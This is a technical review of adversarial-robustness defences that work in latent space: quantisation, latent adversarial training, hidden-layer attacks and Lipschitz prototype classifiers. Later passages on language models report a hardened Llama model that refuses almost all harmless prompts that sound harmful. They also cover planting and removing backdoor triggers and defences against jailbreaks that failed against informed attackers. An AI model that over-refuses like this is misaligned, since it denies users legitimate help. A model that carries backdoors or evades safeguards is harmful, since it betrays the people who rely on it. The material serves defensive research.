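A fair evaluation of a discrete code needs an attack that uses an approximate gradient. The attack also needs many steps and several restarts, because the approximation is often wrong near a boundary. The evaluation can also include a feature-matching attack on the encoder's output, which bypasses the rounding. Gradient-free attacks provide a further check.

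Some designers rely on the missing gradient as the defence. *Q-MLLM* (2025) quantises the image features in a multimodal language model to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around the model's safety training. Its evidence includes loss curves that level off over 2,000 attack iterations, which it attributes to the blocked gradient path. The flat curves show that this search stalled, but a straight-through gradient might restart it.

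### A quantised code with a Lipschitz-constrained encoder

Kyatham, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience*, combined rounding with a limit on the encoder. Like Defense-GAN, their LQ-VAE rebuilds each image before an unchanged classifier sees it, but it needs only one pass and no search:

1. A variational encoder maps the image to 64 latent coordinates. A penalty on its gradient keeps its stretching factor near K = 0.1.
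2. Each coordinate becomes +1 if it lies between −0.674 and 0.674, and −1 otherwise. For a standard normal variable, the two are equally likely.
3. A decoder rebuilds the image from the 64 bits.

During training, a second decoder receives a smooth version of step 2, so that gradients can reach the encoder.

Kyatham and colleagues calculated how often a perturbation would flip bits. They took its size as 0.3, the per-pixel budget on MNIST, so each coordinate moves by at most 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Each bit then has about a 1.9% chance of flipping, and the chance that exactly six of the 64 flip is about 0.1%.

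This calculation is too optimistic if K refers to L2 distance, as the gradient penalty implies. Changing each of MNIST's 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, which allows a latent shift of 0.84. An attacker who could steer the latent coordinates freely would concentrate that shift on those nearest a threshold, and by a rough count could flip about two dozen bits. The penalty also applies only at training images, so training aims for K but does not guarantee it.

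Against attacks on the classifier alone, LQ-VAE averaged 93.76% on MNIST and 77.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a little better than Defense-GAN. Kyatham and colleagues wrote that the binary layer left gradients zero or undefined, "making a gradient based attack on the defense mechanism impossible". They did nevertheless try BPDA on the whole system, using

(η² − z²) / (c + |η² − z²|)

as a smooth stand-in for step 2, where η is the threshold. A small c follows the real step closely but lets almost no gradient through away from the threshold, so the choice of c affects how strong the attack is.

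Accuracy under this attack was 83.70% on MNIST and 57.41% on Fashion-MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST figure is about ten points below any of the three FGSM results on the classifier alone. But this attack was also single-step FGSM. BPDA approximated the missing gradient, but with only one step the attacker had no chance to correct its errors. Tramèr and colleagues found with thirteen other defences that an adaptive attack can be too weak to test a defence properly.

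### Image tokenisers under AutoAttack

Newer systems use vector quantisation, which extends rounding to many dimensions. The system replaces each piece of the encoder's output with the nearest vector in a learned list, called a codebook. Many multimodal models turn images into sequences of these codebook entries, called tokens. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested whether this protects the models against adversarial examples.

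UniTok, a tokeniser whose features can also classify images, was tested using AutoAttack with a straight-through gradient. The table gives its average accuracy on three datasets, including ImageNet. The lower rows show versions whose encoder was fine-tuned on adversarial images, with the codebook unchanged.

| Tokeniser | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
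| Fine-tuned at 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuned at 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned at 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| Fine-tuned at 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

Quantisation gave the original encoder no protection, even at a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. The fine-tuning used no labels and trained the encoder to give an altered image the same output, before quantisation, that the original encoder gave the clean one.

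Bhagwatkar and colleagues also attacked tokenisers by moving the encoder's output as far as possible from its clean position, without using the codebook, any labels or the rest of the model. At all but the smallest budgets, this worked nearly as well as attacking the whole classifier. Measuring the distance before quantisation worked better than measuring it afterwards.

Attacks on another tokeniser, TiTok, changed an average of 125 or 126 of an image's 128 tokens even when they failed to change the answer. Small perturbations can therefore push an image's latents into different quantisation cells when the encoder has not been adversarially trained. After adversarial fine-tuning, the tokens were stable.

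### DEFEAT

*Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines quantisation with adversarial training in a method called DEFEAT. The method applies to vision-language models such as CLIP, which map images and text into one latent space and classify an image by finding the closest description, such as "a photo of a dog". Retraining such a model takes a lot of computation. Prompt tuning instead leaves the model frozen and learns only a few vectors that replace the wording of the description.

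In DEFEAT, as described in a Paper Notes summary of *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack*, the frozen image encoder outputs one feature vector for the whole image and one for each patch. DEFEAT quantises and rebuilds the patch vectors, combines them into a second image vector, and compares both image vectors with the text. It then averages the two sets of class probabilities. Quantising the whole-image vector directly works worse, because a single wrong codebook entry would misclassify the image. The prompts and the quantiser train on adversarial images made with three steps of PGD.

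The evaluation covers 15 datasets. The table gives the summary's averages over 11 of them, using 16 training images per class and a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. APT and FAP are earlier methods that combine prompt tuning with adversarial training.

| Method | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 33.67% | 10.79% |
| APT | 51.08% | 20.26% |
| FAP | 50.50% | 19.82% |
| DEFEAT | 50.98% | 36.05% |

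DEFEAT gains almost 16 points under attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Quantisation alone seems to contribute little. In one comparison, rebuilding the features from discrete codes raised accuracy under attack from 11.21% to 12.90% and lowered clean accuracy from 19.44% to 17.90%. The encoder also used weights that an earlier method, TeCoA, had trained adversarially.

The 100-step attack is much more thorough than the single-step attack used on LQ-VAE. The quantiser is trained with a straight-through gradient, so PGD's gradients would normally pass through it too. But according to the summary, PGD was the only attack used, and nobody has tested DEFEAT against an attack designed for quantisation.

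The unquantised branch is an obvious target because an attack on it alone would bypass the quantiser. If an attacker gets it to give a wrong class 90% and the right one 5%, the quantised branch must favour the right class over the wrong one by more than 85 percentage points for the averaged prediction to be correct. Another attack could push the patch vectors into the wrong cells before quantisation, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did with tokenisers.

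## Latent adversarial training, which perturbs hidden layers during training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) extends adversarial training from the input image to a network's hidden layers. It began as a short fine-tuning step for image classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. Most recent work applies it to language models, with a different aim.

### Fragile layers inside a robust network

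In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) split adversarially trained networks at a hidden layer. They then attacked the layers after the split by running PGD on the latent representation.

Such an attack needs a latent budget. They made it proportional to the average, over the test images, of

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖∞,

where g is the encoder and x′ is an ordinary adversarial version of x. This is the largest change that the image attack causes in any single latent coordinate.

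On every dataset, the heads were less robust than the whole network. Robustness generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues also estimated Lipschitz constants by adding noise to the inputs. Adversarial training had lowered the constant of the whole network but had not consistently lowered the constants of the heads.

However, the latent budget allows larger changes than an image attack causes. Suppose an image attack moves one of 1,000 latent coordinates by 0.5 and the others by 0.1. The representation then moves by an L2 distance of about 3.2. With a latent budget of 0.5 per coordinate, PGD can move every coordinate by 0.5, for a distance of about 15.8. Many of the points it can reach may not correspond to any image within the image budget, so a fragile head does not prove that the network has a weakness an attacker can exploit.

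### Fine-tuning on latent perturbations

Kumari and colleagues' version of LAT starts from an adversarially trained network and repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and attack them with PGD as usual.
2. Compute the clean images' representations at one chosen layer, and set the latent budget from the distance that adversarial images move that layer.
3. Run PGD on the representations within this budget.
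4. Adjust the weights to reduce ω times the loss on the adversarial images plus (1 − ω) times the loss on the perturbed representations.

On CIFAR-10 the best value of ω was 0.2, which puts most of the weight on the latent perturbations. Inflating the latent space during training would not make these perturbations harmless, because adversarial images would then move the representations further and the budget set in step 2 would grow to match. Goodfellow and colleagues had perturbed hidden layers by a fixed amount, so inflation made their perturbations harmless.

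Fine-tuning took one to five passes through the training data. The table compares it with the same amount of extra adversarial training. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine.

| Dataset | More adversarial training | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40% / 92.92% | 98.38% / 93.31% |
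| CIFAR-10 | 87.27% / 46.19% | 87.80% / 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.38% / 22.21% | 60.94% / 26.41% |
| SVHN | 91.88% / 53.52% | 91.65% / 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 91.83% / 16.04% | 89.86% / 20.11% |

Adding random noise to the same layer did not help, leaving CIFAR-10 accuracy at 46.41%, so the gain depends on choosing the direction of the perturbation. The exact layer mattered less, since accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 53.50% when training picked one of four layers at random for each update.

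An independent test confirmed most of the CIFAR-10 gain. Croce and Hein measured 49.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.9 points below the published figure but 5.1 above Mądry's network, which has the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy. This gain over adversarial training is larger than those of Adv-DPNP, Angular-AT or A3. The comparison isn't controlled, because Croce and Hein did not test a version with only the extra adversarial training, and early stopping took a wider network to 53.42% without latent perturbation.

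Kumari and colleagues explain the gain with Lipschitz constants. A network's constant is at most the product of the encoder's and the head's, so reducing the head's constant can make the whole network less sensitive to input changes. In the ratio m/L, perturbing the latent representation trains the head to have a larger margin m. The adversarial images in step 4 are still needed to keep the encoder's L low.

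*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) describes a variant that needs less computation, perturbing the image and the hidden layers together in a single gradient step. In a toy problem with one robust feature and one fragile feature, a model trained with FGSM relied heavily on the fragile feature, while a model trained with the variant learned to use the robust one. Single steps do not always work, though. When Kumari and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM in the latent part of their method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 48.83%.

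### From latent perturbations back to images

To exploit a fragile head, an attacker has to find an image that produces the harmful latent representation. Kumari and colleagues' Latent Attack searches for such an image by alternating two stages. The first runs PGD in latent space to find a nearby representation that the head misclassifies. The second adjusts the image, within the normal budget, to bring its representation as close as possible to that target.

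The attack exploited the fragility of the hidden layers but was only about as strong as PGD on the image. Accuracy under the attack was 47.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.41% for ten-step PGD, and 22.87% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.01%. The difference was clear only on MNIST, where accuracy was 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for 100-step PGD.

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, turned latent perturbations into training images instead. Their method, LAD, works in five steps:

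1. Train a decoder to rebuild images from the classifier's latent representations.
2. Take the representations of 20 to 200 images from two classes and fit a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between them.
3. Move an image's representation at right angles to this boundary, towards the other class. Learned weights decide how much each coordinate moves.
4. Decode the result into an image.
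5. Fine-tune the classifier on the original and decoded images, giving both the original label.

The method doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, so the decoded images vary more than those from FGSM, but their labels become unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues moved a handwritten 0 towards the class 5, the images near the boundary were ambiguous even to people. Accuracy on clean images fell when they fine-tuned on images moved further, and they attribute this to the ambiguous images.

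The table gives accuracy on adversarial images made against the original classifier with a perturbation of 0.3. For CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the task was to tell whether the person was smiling.

| Dataset and attack | Original classifier | After LAD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 1.77% | 21.67% |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.60% | 9.44% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 17.20% | 21.60% |
| SVHN, PGD | 30.40% | 32.56% |
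| CelebA, FGSM | 52.75% | 50.90% |
| CelebA, PGD | 12.25% | 11.75% |

These are transferred attacks, so a white-box attack on the fine-tuned classifier would probably reduce accuracy further. Even against transferred PGD attacks, LAD kept only 9.44% accuracy on MNIST, whereas Mądry's network keeps 88.50% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget.

Zhou and colleagues also report that LAD raised clean accuracy on MNIST from 99.13% to 99.34%, while fine-tuning on PGD examples lowered it to 90.98%. But they made LAD's training images from 500 of the 10,000 test images. That overlap could explain the gain, which amounts to 21 test images.

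### LAFEAT: hidden layers as a guide for the attacker

At the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2021, Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, presented a stronger way to use hidden layers in an attack. Their attack changes only the image and stays within the usual budget, but takes its gradients from inside the network as well as from the output:

1. Freeze the defended network and attach a small classifier to each of its hidden blocks. Each consists of an averaging step and one linear layer, trained on the ordinary training images.
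2. Choose the hidden block that helps the attack most. This is usually the last block before the output.
3. Run PGD on a weighted mixture of that block's logits and the network's own logits. Try several weights.
4. Once the small classifier gives a wrong answer, drop it and attack the output alone.
5. Test the finished image on the original network.

The attack divides each set of logits by the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong-class logit, so very large logits cannot make the gradient vanish. It also uses momentum and a shrinking step size, and targets each wrong class separately.

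The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the 24 models Yu and colleagues tested. The perturbation budget was 8/255, or 0.031 for TRADES. Manifold regularisation penalises abrupt changes in the loss as the image changes. The stylised defence trains on adversarial examples generated by a neural network, and feature scattering trains on images whose features lie far from the clean ones.

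| Defence | Claimed | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |
| Stylised adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Prototype conformity loss | 32.32% | 0.28% | 0.03% |
| Feature scattering | 60.60% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Adversarial training with hypersphere embedding | 62.14% | 53.74% | 53.64% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |

LAFEAT lowered some accuracies to as much as 77 points below the published claims, but AutoAttack had already produced nearly all of that drop. LAFEAT never beat AutoAttack by more than 2.33 points. It is also faster. Against TRADES, it needed only 15 steps to overtake ten 100-step runs of AutoAttack's logit-ratio attack.

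Yu and colleagues tested every combination of four components of the attack, and adding the hidden features always improved it more than adding any other available component. If a defence hardens only the final layer, the output's gradient can become almost useless to an attacker, who can still use an earlier layer to find which way to change the image. Evaluators should therefore attack the hidden layers too, particularly when the defence changes the loss at the output.

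Shaping the hidden layers is not enough either. The prototype conformity loss acts on several hidden layers, but in the network trained with it, the most useful block to attack was still a hidden one, the sixth from the end.

Yu and colleagues also tested a defence by comparing two wide residual networks, one given ordinary adversarial training and the other also trained to classify the same adversarial images correctly from its hidden blocks. The additional training raised clean accuracy from 79.56% to 83.53%, but accuracy under LAFEAT only from 41.05% to 41.26%. Their method adds classifiers to the hidden layers without perturbing the representations there, so the experiment doesn't test Kumari and colleagues' version of LAT, which Yu and colleagues left out of their comparison.

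### Training for failures nobody has foreseen

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the method for a new purpose, to protect deployed models against failures that developers do not know about and so cannot train against directly. One example is a trojan, or backdoor, which someone plants in the training data so that a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture, produces a chosen wrong answer. A developer who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by searching through inputs.

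Casper and colleagues perturb the latent representation because an unknown input can cause a failure only by producing some harmful latent state, and that state may be easier to find directly than the input. They do not assume that an attacker can alter activations inside the network. Some latent states correspond to no input, so the training also covers failures that could never happen.

Their objective is the one from adversarial training, with the perturbation moved behind the encoder:

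minimise over the weights: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(h(g(x) + δ), y) ].

Here h is the head. This version includes no adversarial images, unlike Kumari and colleagues' version. PGD finds δ, and clipping keeps each coordinate within the range of values in the current batch.

Latent coordinates can have very different ranges, so a single limit on the perturbation is harder to justify than it is for pixels. Casper and colleagues tried both an ordinary norm and one scaled to each coordinate's spread, and found no clear difference. They chose which layer to perturb by trial and error, settling on the last layer before the final averaging in the image classifier and an early layer in the language models, such as the third of 24 or the fourth of 32.

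In every experiment they planted eight trojans in the model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with LAT, adversarial training or random latent noise. They tried several perturbation sizes, saved the model at many points during fine-tuning and plotted the best trade-offs they found between clean and robust performance.

The image experiments used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it against 18 kinds of attack that none of the methods had trained on. LAT gave all the best trade-offs. It improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature of the image, the difference was only 1.5%. Adversarial training made most of the saved models more vulnerable to the new attacks.

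The head in this experiment was linear, since only an averaging step and one linear layer followed the perturbed layer. With a linear head, the worst L2 perturbation of size ε reduces the correct class's lead over each rival by a fixed amount, if clipping is ignored. Training against it nearly amounts to requiring a latent margin of ε, as several losses based on class centres do, and does not constrain the encoder's L. Casper and colleagues left FGSM and PGD out of the test because adversarial training uses attacks of that kind. Their results are therefore evidence about unfamiliar attacks and are not comparable with AutoAttack scores.

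LAT's advantage was smaller on text. Words are discrete, so the comparison method perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model assigns to its input tokens. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT improved the area under the curve by 1.1% more than this method did on human-written adversarial texts and by 1.0% more on trojans.

Casper and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B-chat to forget undesirable text and trojans planted in it. LAT matched or beat embedding perturbations at making the model forget the text. It was better at removing trojans on one dataset and worse on the other, although the trojans were the same. Under some settings, every method, including random noise, strengthened a trojan. Casper and colleagues conclude that LAT is less predictable than adversarial training and harder to configure, and that the size of a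 latent perturbation has no clear meaning.

### Targeted perturbations in language models

Casper and colleagues' perturbations push the model away from the right answer in any direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead choose perturbations that make a particular harmful answer more likely, then train the model to give the harmless one anyway. They perturb four evenly spaced layers, only at the positions of the user's prompt, with a separate L2 limit for each layer.

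Sheshadri and colleagues combined targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) with refusal training and embedding perturbations on Llama-3-8B. Across six kinds of jailbreak test, the highest attack success rate was 6.8%, compared with 14.3% for refusal training alone. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Targeted LAT also suppressed backdoors whose triggers the trainers did not know, which ordinary preference training had mostly failed to do. However, safeguards that act on language models' representations have also failed against attackers who knew about them, including those in the model that Sheshadri and colleagues hardened.

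Later papers compare other defences with LAT. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, uses a version trained for 500 steps, with 16 PGD steps for each perturbation.

A recent retest found that LAT reduced usefulness much more than previously reported. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their hardened Llama-2 model still complied with 96.2% of harmless requests. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found that six attacks each succeeded at most 1% of the time against a Llama-2 model with LAT. But the model scored 13% on harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original model, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.4% to 7.7%. On Llama-3, the mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. The two studies used different tests of harmless requests, which may explain part of the disagreement.

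The model trained with LAT also refused 99.6% of a set of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. A model that refuses almost everything will resist almost every jailbreak, so a low attack success rate means little unless the model is also tested on harmless prompts.

Le and colleagues tried to avoid this drawback by training on 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", instead of harmful requests. The perturbation pushes the model towards the wrong response to a statement, and training restores the right one. On Llama-3, attack success was at most 6% and the mathematics score was 73.7%. On Llama-2, the most effective attack's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%. The method still refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, barely fewer than LAT. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) also applies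 targeted LAT to personality statements.

Other researchers have recently tried to reduce the computation that LAT requires. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied language models used as classifiers. They estimate that eight steps of PGD account for about two thirds of LAT's computation, even though the perturbation is in latent space. Their method computes the perturbation on a copy of the model without the quarter of feed-forward neurons that matter least to the loss, then applies that perturbation to the full model.

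They also freeze the model's original weights and train only a small correction to its hidden states. Correcting the last token alone does not work, because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into it. If the next layer gives the last token a weight of 0.4 and three perturbed earlier tokens 0.2 each, a perfect correction of the last token still leaves 60% of the mixture perturbed. He and colleagues therefore correct several consecutive tokens at the end of the input.

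Together, the two changes cut the computation per training step by an average of 29.6% and left only 0.0118% of the parameters to train, but they moderately reduced robustness. The correction worked best in early or middle layers and was generally ineffective in late ones. Casper and colleagues had also chosen early layers for language models, but for images they chose the last layer before the final averaging.

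## Lipschitz-trained prototypes and Gaussian latent classes

Kumari and colleagues' latent adversarial training still needed adversarial images to keep the encoder's Lipschitz constant L low. Two methods from 2026 deal with L more directly. Khan and colleagues penalise the encoder for amplifying small random changes, then classify by the nearest prototype. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from an encoder that other researchers had trained adversarially, estimates L around each image and fits a Gaussian distribution to each class. Both methods use a head simple enough to give a formula for the latent margin.

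### The prototype margin

Let d⁺ be the distance from an input to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The lower bound on the margin, worked out earlier for class centres, is then

m = ½ (d⁻ − d⁺).

With latent distances of 5 and 2, the margin is at least 1.5, and an encoder with L = 3 gives a certified radius of 1.5/3 = 0.5.

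This formula is often pessimistic. The boundary between two prototypes is a flat plane halfway between them, and an input's distance from that plane is

(d⁻² − d⁺²) / 2D,

where D is the distance between the prototypes. With distances of 5 and 2, D can be anything from 3 to 7. The distance to the plane is 1.5 when D is 7, which happens only if the input lies on the straight line between the prototypes. It rises to 2.1 when D is 5 and to 3.5 when D is 3.

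In high dimensions the two formulas can differ greatly, because an image is usually far from both prototypes compared with the gap between them. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, trained prototypes directly on the pixels of MNIST digits. The average guaranteed radius was 0.39 by the half-difference and 1.86 by the distance to the plane. Also using the fact that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 raised it to 1.96, close to the exact average of 1.99.

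### Certified prototypes, in pixels and in a perceptual metric

Prototypes in pixel space need no encoder, so L is 1 and the margin is itself a certified radius. Voráček and Hein used 400 prototypes per class and trained them to maximise the certified radius, up to a cap that stopped a few easy images from dominating. The classifier got 97.3% of clean MNIST digits right and 73.0% under any change of L2 length up to 1.58. The 73.0% is exact, so no future attack can lower it. The best neural network with a deterministic certificate in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 62.8%.

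Randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 did better than the prototypes at a radius of 1.5, with 81.8% against 75.5%. At a radius of 2 it certified nothing, while the prototypes kept 56.1%. A better certificate can also show that an existing model is more robust than previously certified. The half-difference gave an earlier prototype classifier a certified accuracy of only 34.4% at a radius of 1.58, but Voráček and Hein calculated that the classifier's exact robust accuracy was 67.1%.

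On CIFAR-10, the same approach reached only 49.2% clean accuracy and 36.4% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.25. Pixel distances poorly reflect what a photograph shows, so Voráček and Hein moved the prototypes into the latent space of AlexNet, an older image classifier whose weights they left fixed. They measured distance there with an unweighted version of LPIPS, a perceptual metric that matches people's judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. This version scales the features at each position in several layers to length 1, then takes the Euclidean distance between the two images' features.

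With this metric, clean accuracy rose to 80.3%. Against changes limited by LPIPS distance, certified accuracy was 40.5% and accuracy under the strongest attack tested was 70.3%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from earlier work had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under attacks limited by the same metric.

The certificate does not carry over to pixels, because Voráček and Hein certified a latent margin and nothing in AlexNet's training keeps the Lipschitz constant L low. Under L-infinity attacks, accuracy was 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at the usual 8/255. At an L2 budget of 0.25 it was 29%, lower than the 36.4% that the pixel-space prototypes guarantee, even though clean accuracy was 31 points higher.

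### The Lipschitz penalty

Khan and colleagues try to lower L during training. For each training image x, they draw a neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. The penalty is

max( 0, ‖g(y) − g(x)‖² − L²‖y − x‖² ),

where L is now a target chosen by the designer. The penalty is zero if the encoder g stretches the distance between the pair by no more than L. Training minimises cross-entropy plus λ times this penalty, and draws new neighbours for every batch. On MNIST, with σ = 0.1, a neighbour is typically 28 × 0.1 = 2.8 away from the image. At the chosen target of L = 0.032, the two latent representations may be only 0.09 apart.

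The method needs one extra forward pass per batch, which is far less computation than the repeated attacks in adversarial training require. After this stage, Khan and colleagues freeze the encoder and train one prototype per class. They store each prototype as an image and pass it through the encoder to get its position in latent space, so a person can see what the classifier compares an input with.

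Lowering L can leave the certified radius m/L unchanged, because it also pulls the prototypes together and so shrinks the margin m. Suppose halving L from 3 to 1.5 also halves the latent distances, from 5 and 2 to 2.5 and 1. The margin then falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the radius stays at 0.5. The margin is also at most half the latent distance between the two prototypes, and that latent distance is at most L times the pixel distance between the prototype images. If L holds across the whole input space, the radius is therefore at most half that pixel distance, however small L is. At L = 0, the encoder maps every image to the same point, so it cannot separate the classes.

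### Why the radius is empirical

The penalty samples random directions, while an attacker looks for the worst one. A linear encoder from 784 pixels to 16 latent coordinates, the sizes used for MNIST, stretches a change in the worst direction at least √(784/16) = 7 times as much as a change in a typical random direction. For the CIFAR-10 encoder, with 3,072 inputs and 64 latent coordinates, the factor is about the same. Real encoders are not linear, but one built from ReLU units and max pooling is linear close to almost any image, so it has the same problem.

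Training did not meet the target even in random directions. The table gives results at the end of training for L = 0.032 and λ = 10. The stretch is an average over sampled pairs, so the true Lipschitz constant is higher. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, here reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Pairs over the target | Average stretch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 0.028 |
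| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.081 |
| Imagenette | 55% | 0.041 |

Raising λ to 100 cut the share of violations to 4%, 40% and 13%. Clean accuracy was lower than at λ = 1 by 0.4 points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues state that dividing the margin by their target L gives no certified radius, and call all their robustness results empirical.

The choice of target mattered less than the theory suggests. Above about 0.7, the penalty had almost no effect because ordinary training already kept the sampled pairs within that limit. At 0.032, it had almost the same effect as at zero. In practice, the method therefore discourages any movement of the latent representation under noise, while cross-entropy counteracts the penalty by keeping the classes apart.

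### Results with three heads and two encoders

Khan and colleagues tested two encoders, with and without the penalty, each with three heads: a linear head, a support vector machine (SVM), which favours wide margins, and the nearest-prototype head, called GLVQ. The heads share a frozen encoder, which has two convolutional layers for MNIST and three for the other datasets. Every model was trained for 50 epochs in each of five cross-validation splits. The table gives clean accuracy.

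| Encoder and head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, linear | 98.24% | 78.97% | 73.20% |
| Ordinary, SVM | 98.34% | 78.79% | 78.14% |
| Ordinary, GLVQ | 97.82% | 79.18% | 76.40% |
| Lipschitz, linear | 98.36% | 76.31% | 65.19% |
| Lipschitz, SVM | 98.46% | 76.82% | 68.35% |
| Lipschitz, GLVQ | 98.09% | 76.49% | 67.19% |

On MNIST, the Lipschitz encoder with prototypes kept 52.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.20, where every model with an ordinary encoder fell to about zero. Under FGSM it kept about 81% at 0.20 and 43% at 0.40. The average L2 change needed in a Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the other two heads. These results clearly improve on no defence, but Mądry's network keeps 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 0.3.

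The gains were smaller on colour images. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz encoder with prototypes was the most robust of the six models under FGSM and PGD, but the Lipschitz penalty made no difference under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which needed a change of length 0.194 to fool prototypes on either encoder. Spread evenly over an image, that change is less than 1/255 per value, and the usual 8/255 budget allows changes nine times as long. In tests by Pang and colleagues, fooling an adversarially trained network took an average change of 0.63.

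On Imagenette, the best model depended on the attack. Under PGD, the SVM on the Lipschitz encoder did best at budgets where accuracy was still substantial. Under FGSM, prototypes on the Lipschitz encoder led from a budget of about 0.016 up, with 10.8% accuracy at the largest budget, 0.067. The Carlini-Wagner distance rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within one standard deviation. That attack was also unstable, since its result for the undefended linear model changed from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs.

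Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of head mattered more than the penalty. Prototypes on an ordinary encoder were already more robust to FGSM than the other two heads on all three datasets. The paper is inconsistent about whether the penalty helped the linear and SVM heads on colour images. The results section describes a clear benefit at small budgets, but the discussion limits it to MNIST.

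Another weakness of the comparison between heads is that the attacks maximised different losses, cross-entropy for the linear and SVM heads and the GLVQ loss for prototypes. This difference could matter, because changing only the loss moved accuracy by about 84 points for Max-Mahalanobis centres. Khan and colleagues had a similar problem in preliminary tests, when they mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attacker maximised. This weakened the attack and made the models look much more robust than they were.

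Khan and colleagues ran PGD with a single restart and did not use AutoAttack, as they acknowledge. None of the six models had adversarial training, so the experiments cannot show whether the penalty could replace it or improve results when combined with it.

### Limiting L by construction

Other designers build the limit into the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, points out that every feed-forward network of standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant. The difficulty is knowing its value and keeping the resulting certificates large enough to be useful. Once the value is known, certifying an image takes a single forward pass.

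One way to know L is to use orthogonal weight matrices. Multiplying by such a matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so a stack of these layers cannot enlarge a change in the image, provided the operations between them do not enlarge it either. The network then has L = 1. The difference between two class scores changes by at most √2 for each unit of change in the image, so if the top class leads by 1, the certified radius is at least 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

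These networks had long been hard to scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced convolutions with orthogonal matrices and fixed shifts of the image's features, and used updates that keep the matrices orthogonal throughout training. They scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. Khan and colleagues' penalty is easier to add to an existing network, but it cannot give such a guarantee.

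### Gaussian latent classes

A prototype treats all directions in latent space alike. Emmanouilidis and colleagues describe each class k by a Gaussian distribution instead, with a centre μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ that records how widely the class spreads in each direction. The surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids. A latent representation z gets the score

−(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) − ln det Σₖ + 2 ln πₖ,

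where πₖ is the share of the data belonging to class k, and the class with the highest score wins. The first term is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance, which now depends on direction as well as length. Statisticians know the rule as quadratic discriminant analysis.

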